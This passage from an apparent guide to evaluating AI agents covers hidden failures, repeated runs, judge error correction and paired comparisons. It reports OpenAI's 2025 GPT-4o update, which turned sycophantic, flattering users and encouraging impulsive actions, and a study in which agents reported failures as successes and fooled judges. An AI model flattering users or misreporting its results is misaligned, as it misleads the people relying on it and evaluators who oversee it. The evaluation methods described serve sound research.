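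The 79% includes cases where the user noticed the failure and left. In addition, 63% of conversations contained only one user message, so they had no later message that could show a reaction. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no visible reaction. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old requests. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but the design nearly guaranteed this because no user was there to reply.

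Whether a failure is visible also depends on the user. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) analysed about 21,000 conversations. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 59% of those failures were visible. The least skilled had failures in 24%, and 12% of those were visible. So about 38% of the most skilled users' conversations had a visible failure, compared with 3% of the least skilled users'. Skilled users failed more often partly because they tried harder tasks, but their failure rate was less than three times that of the least skilled. Counting complaints would make it look about 13 times as high. If a shop's agent attracts many beginners, complaints may fall even though the agent hasn't improved.

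An evaluator therefore needs to check a random sample of conversations in which nobody complained. For returns, the shop can also write to customers a week later to name the shirt it received and ask whether that was the right one.

### The update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release because it had made the model too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's tests. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the problem worse.

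Before the release, most of OpenAI's automatic tests gave good results. Users who tried the update in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, and it released the update because users had responded well. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

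An A/B test can show which version users prefer, but not whether they have a good reason for preferring it. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The shopping chatbot trained on immediate ratings had the same problem. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour concerns even when A/B tests look good.

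### Privacy

Checking conversations in which nobody complained means reading them, and they may contain addresses, card details and private messages. SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to share their logs, and the researchers used software to remove names, contact details and passwords before releasing the data. But asking permission affects who is in the data. SWE-chat's developers are early adopters with public projects, and the dataset leaves out sessions in which the user abandoned all of the agent's work. The average success score in the collected sessions is 73.2 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if 20% of all sessions had been abandoned this way and scored zero.

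Anthropic has far more data, but its privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations. They had Claude classify the reasons for interruptions and checked its classifications against internal data where they could.

A shop can count undone actions without storing most of the text. It needs to record only that a customer reversed a return and how soon, and it can delete the conversation. To find out why customers reverse returns, it can ask some of them for permission to read the full transcript. It should then report whether those who agreed reversed their returns about as often as other customers.

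## Repeating runs, checking judges and comparing agents

An agent that returns the blue shirt today may return the white one tomorrow, even with the same request and order history. Language models generate text partly at random, and a simulated user's replies vary too. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an agent can do a task, and comparing two agents on single runs can put the worse one ahead.

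### Counting repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator runs a task *n* times and the agent succeeds *c* times. Yao and colleagues, who introduced pass^k with τ-bench, estimate pass@k (at least one of *k* runs succeeds) and pass^k (all *k* succeed) by counting the possible groups of *k* runs:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}} \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

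If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs, 15 of the 70 possible groups of four runs contain four successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. There are only two failures, so every group of four contains a success and pass@4 is 1. Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average over many sets of eight runs. Here it gives 0.75⁴, or about 0.32.

The evaluator should calculate these figures for each task first and then average them over tasks. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% chance of passing each task has a pass^3 of 42%. An agent that always passes three quarters of the tasks and always fails the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^3 is 75%.

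For the pair of shirt tasks, one for each colour, the averages are:

| What the agent does | Average success | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a shirt at random | 50% | 94% | 6% |
| Always returns the first shirt listed | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Asks, then returns the shirt the user names | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The wide gap between pass@4 and pass^4 exposes the random guesser, but not the agent that always picks the first shirt.

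pass@k suits work where someone can look at several attempts and keep the best, such as drafts of a program. A customer returning a shirt gets one attempt, so pass^k is more relevant.

### Same number of successes, different winner

The 2026 competition based on CAR-bench, the test of car voice assistants, shows how much this choice matters. The organisers ranked teams by pass^3 on 30 hidden tasks. In one track, every team had to use an open model from the gpt-oss family. *Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) describes the winning entry, which succeeded in 57 of 90 runs, exactly as many as the runner-up. The counts below are calculated from the published totals.

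| Successful runs out of three | Winner, tasks | Runner-up, tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 10 | 7 |
| **pass^3** | 60.0% | 50.0% |
| **pass@3** | 66.7% | 76.7% |

The winner repeated its successes more reliably, but the runner-up solved more tasks at least once and would have ranked first by pass@3. Ranking by average success would have produced a tie.

Matveev's harness uses code to enforce the fixed rules, such as the one that blocks high beams while the fog lights are on, so following them doesn't depend on the model. Matveev credits this for the consistency and suggests it also prevented some lucky recoveries. This explanation is plausible, but the runner-up's harness may have differed in many ways, and Matveev doesn't report a test with the coded rules removed.

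The winner also led by only three tasks, or 10 points. If we treat the two sets of results as independent, the 95% interval around that difference extends about 25 points either way. The lead is enough to award a prize, but too small to predict who would win on another 30 tasks.

The winning harness had a pass^3 of 87.3% on 125 public tasks and 60.0% on the hidden ones. Matveev considers the hidden tasks harder, but also used the public tasks during development, so the harness may be better fitted to them. Evaluators should compare agents on tasks that neither developer has seen.

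*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic, 2026) describes an open-track entry in which a program checked each action before the agent took it. Its pass@3 was 80.0%, against 66.7% for the organisers' baseline, but its pass^3 was only one task better (53.3% against 50.0%). It did worst on ambiguous requests, with a pass^3 of 40%. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that code can verify that the agent asked a question and got a "yes", but not whether it should have asked.

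### How much a score varies by chance

Scores also vary between runs on larger tests. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each coding agent ten times on the same 500 problems. An unchanged agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. An evaluator who runs each agent only once could easily mistake such a difference for progress. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) compared four models and found that single-run evaluations changed their order 29.3% of the time.

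Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In Bjarnason and colleagues' study, scores still varied between runs when the temperature was set to 0, and one agent's average fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An evaluator who changes the temperature may therefore be testing an agent that performs differently from the one people will use.

Computing resources also affect scores. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed by 6 points between the set-ups with the most and the least computing resources. Models being compared should therefore run on the same machines, with the same simulated user and judge. Unless the evaluator wants to compare whole products, the models should also use the same harness, because the ranking of models in AM-Bench changed when the harness changed.

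### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A program can compare databases, but deciding whether a question was useful usually takes a judge. To find out how often the judge is wrong, people should label a random sample of the runs without seeing its verdicts. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 transcripts this way, using the same information as the judge. This tests whether the judge agrees with people who have the same evidence, but not whether that evidence is sufficient. To correct a success rate for the judge's errors, the labellers should also see the user's hidden goal and the final state.

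The labels give the judge's sensitivity, *q*₁, which is the share of real successes it recognises, and its specificity, *q*₀, which is the share of real failures it recognises. If *p* is the share of runs that the judge passes, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true success rate as

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

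If a judge recognises 95% of successes and 60% of failures, and passes 80% of an agent's runs, the corrected success rate is 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%. In 100 runs with 73 successes and 27 failures, the judge would pass about 69 of the successes and 11 of the failures, which matches the observed 80%.

This judge agrees with people on about 85% of the runs even though it accepts 40% of failures. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a judge that passed every run would agree with people 90% of the time. The evaluator should therefore report sensitivity and specificity separately.

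The correction also adds uncertainty, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. With 500 judged runs, the raw 80% has a 95% interval of about 3.5 points either way. If the error rates come from 100 labelled successes and 100 labelled failures, Lee and colleagues' method gives an interval of about 63% to 83% for the corrected rate. Labelling more runs or using a better judge would narrow that interval.

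Some judges need only a small correction. On phone tasks with detailed criteria, the judge in *iPrefBench* agreed with people on 97% of 100 outcomes (κ = 0.94). In *iOSWorld* (2026), one judge disagreed with people on 148 criteria, but its errors mostly cancelled out in the average because it was too lenient on 79 and too strict on 69. A second judge gave an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 from people.

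Comparing two agents is riskier, because a judge may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from biology exam questions, on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's scores showed Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that assumed the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. PPI++, a correction method that uses separate human labels for each model, showed Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points.

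Agents could easily differ in this way, for example if one reports success more confidently. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested whether judges could tell real successes on τ²-bench from failures that the agent had reported as successes. No set-up had an AUC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even when the judge had the full task specification. Judges tended to treat a long series of tool calls as evidence of success, even if the calls had changed nothing. They may therefore wrongly pass more failures from an agent that makes more calls. The evaluator should label a sample from each agent, and use the end-state check instead of a judge wherever possible.

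### What judges get right in a transcript

Evaluators also use judges to find where a run went wrong. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026), judges read agents' transcripts from τ-bench's retail tasks and a set of data-science tasks step by step, and explained any error they found. Three professional data scientists then labelled 1,131 of these criticisms. They agreed well on the transcripts that all three labelled, with a Krippendorff's α (another chance-corrected measure) of 0.78.

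| Judge | Errors flagged | Right place and reason | Right place, poor reason | No error there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning | 430 | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning | 453 | 35% | 24% | 41% |
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 60% | 27% | 13% |

Pisupati and colleagues report that people agreed with the strongest judge on the location of about 88% of errors and on the reasoning for about 65%. Pooling their published counts, as in the table, gives slightly lower figures. Either way, a judge is less likely to flag the wrong step than to flag the right step and explain the error incorrectly. For example, it may correctly flag a return call as wrong but attribute the error to a misread request when the agent had miscopied an item number. An evaluator who wants to separate misunderstandings from failed execution should read the transcript and not rely on the judge's explanation.

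The people reviewed only the steps that a judge had flagged, so *Counsel* doesn't count errors that every judge missed. Qwen3-235B looks slightly more precise than GPT-OSS-120B with high reasoning, but it correctly located 216 errors to GPT-OSS-120B's 362, so it must have missed at least 146. The 88% also can't serve as the sensitivity or specificity in Lee and colleagues' formula, because estimating those requires people to label runs that the judge passed as well. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which studies judges of live transaction agents, argues that evaluators should publish a judge's miss rate and use it to correct the reported quality.

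### Comparing agents on the same tasks

If two agents attempt different tasks, one may score higher only because its tasks were easier. Suppose instead that Agents A and B each attempt the same 200 tasks once:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 125 | 25 |
| **A fails** | 15 | 35 |

Agent A passes 75% and Agent B 70%, a difference of 5 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference on each task (1, 0 or −1 here) and calculating the standard error from those:

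$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{variance of the differences}}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 3.1 points and a 95% interval from −1.2 to 11.2. If the evaluator ignored the pairing, the interval would be wider, from −3.7 to 13.7. Both intervals include zero, so 200 tasks aren't enough to establish that A is better.

To plan a test, the evaluator can work out how many tasks would detect a true difference of δ. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, Miller's formula is approximately

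$$n = \frac{7.85\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K + \sigma_B^2/K\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here *K* is the number of runs per task, ω² measures how much the agents' true difference varies between tasks, and each σ² measures how much one agent's results vary between runs of the same task. Suppose the agents' chances of success are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5. Then ω² is 1/12 and each σ² is 1/6. (Miller's own example uses 1/9 for ω², but these assumptions give 1/12.) A 5-point difference then requires:

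| Runs per task | Tasks needed | Runs per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,309 | 1,309 |
| 2 | 785 | 1,570 |
| 4 | 524 | 2,096 |
| 8 | 393 | 3,144 |

Adding tasks is a better use of computing time than repeating runs, but each new task needs an intended goal and a checked answer key, so repeating runs can cost less overall. Under these assumptions, though, at least 262 tasks are needed no matter how many times each is run. Fewer tasks are needed if the agents usually pass and fail the same ones. With the level of disagreement in the 200-task example, about 620 tasks with one run each would be enough. Under the assumptions in the table, running τ-bench's original 165 tasks four times each could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more.

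Related tasks also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tasks. UnderSpecBench's 2,208 requests are rewordings of only 69 jobs, so an agent that can't restart a service will fail many of the requests for that job. Miller accounts for this by grouping related questions when calculating the standard error, which made it three times as large on one reading test. Repeated runs of a task also belong in one group.

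Comparing ten agents involves 45 pairs, and at the usual 5% significance level, about two pairs would appear to differ by chance even if all ten agents were equal. *evalci* (2026), a software package for these calculations, adjusts for the number of comparisons. However, more data won't fix a biased judge, and even the better judge in GAUGE misranked almost a third of the nearly equal pairs.

### A scorecard for two agents

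In this invented example, two shop agents each attempt the same 300 tasks four times. The correct response is to act in 200 tasks, ask a question in 60 and decline in 40. The first three rows cover every run, so each agent's figures in those rows add up to 100%.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct end state | 80% | 74% | 6 (1 to 11) |
| Unintended change | 12% | 3% | 9 (6 to 12) |
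| Job left undone, nothing changed | 8% | 23% | −15 (−20 to −10) |
| Acts when it should act | 91% | 65% | 26 (20 to 32) |
| Asks when it should ask | 40% | 90% | −50 (−61 to −39) |
| Declines when it should decline | 70% | 95% | −25 (−37 to −13) |
| Questions per task | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 (−0.5 to −0.3) |
| Satisfied when the agent finishes | 84% | 70% | 14 (9 to 19) |
| Satisfied after seeing the result | 76% | 71% | 5 (−1 to 11) |
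| pass^4 | 58% | 66% | −8 (−15 to −1) |

Agent A finishes more jobs and pleases more users at first. Agent B is more consistent and makes a quarter as many unintended changes, but it leaves far more jobs undone. An average of the rows would depend on how much weight the evaluator gave to each, so it wouldn't settle the choice.

The evaluator can instead put a price on each kind of failure. Suppose a job left undone costs the customer $5 in time, a question costs $1, and an unintended change costs *L*. The expected costs per task are

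$$\text{A: } 0.12L + 0.50 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.03L + 1.65$$

| Cost of an unintended change | Agent A | Agent B | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $1.10 | $1.80 | A |
| $10 | $1.70 | $1.95 | A, narrowly |
| $100 | $12.50 | $4.65 | B |

The agents cost the same when *L* is about $13. Uncertainty in the rate of unintended changes alone could put that point anywhere from about $10 to $19, so the test doesn't show which agent is better for a shop where a wrong return costs $10. If a mistake loses the customer a $100 shirt, Agent B is clearly better, despite its lower success rate.

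The costs also depend on the mix of tasks. If ambiguous requests are less common among real customers than in the test, Agent A will make fewer wrong guesses. The shop should therefore weight the results by how often customers make each kind of request.
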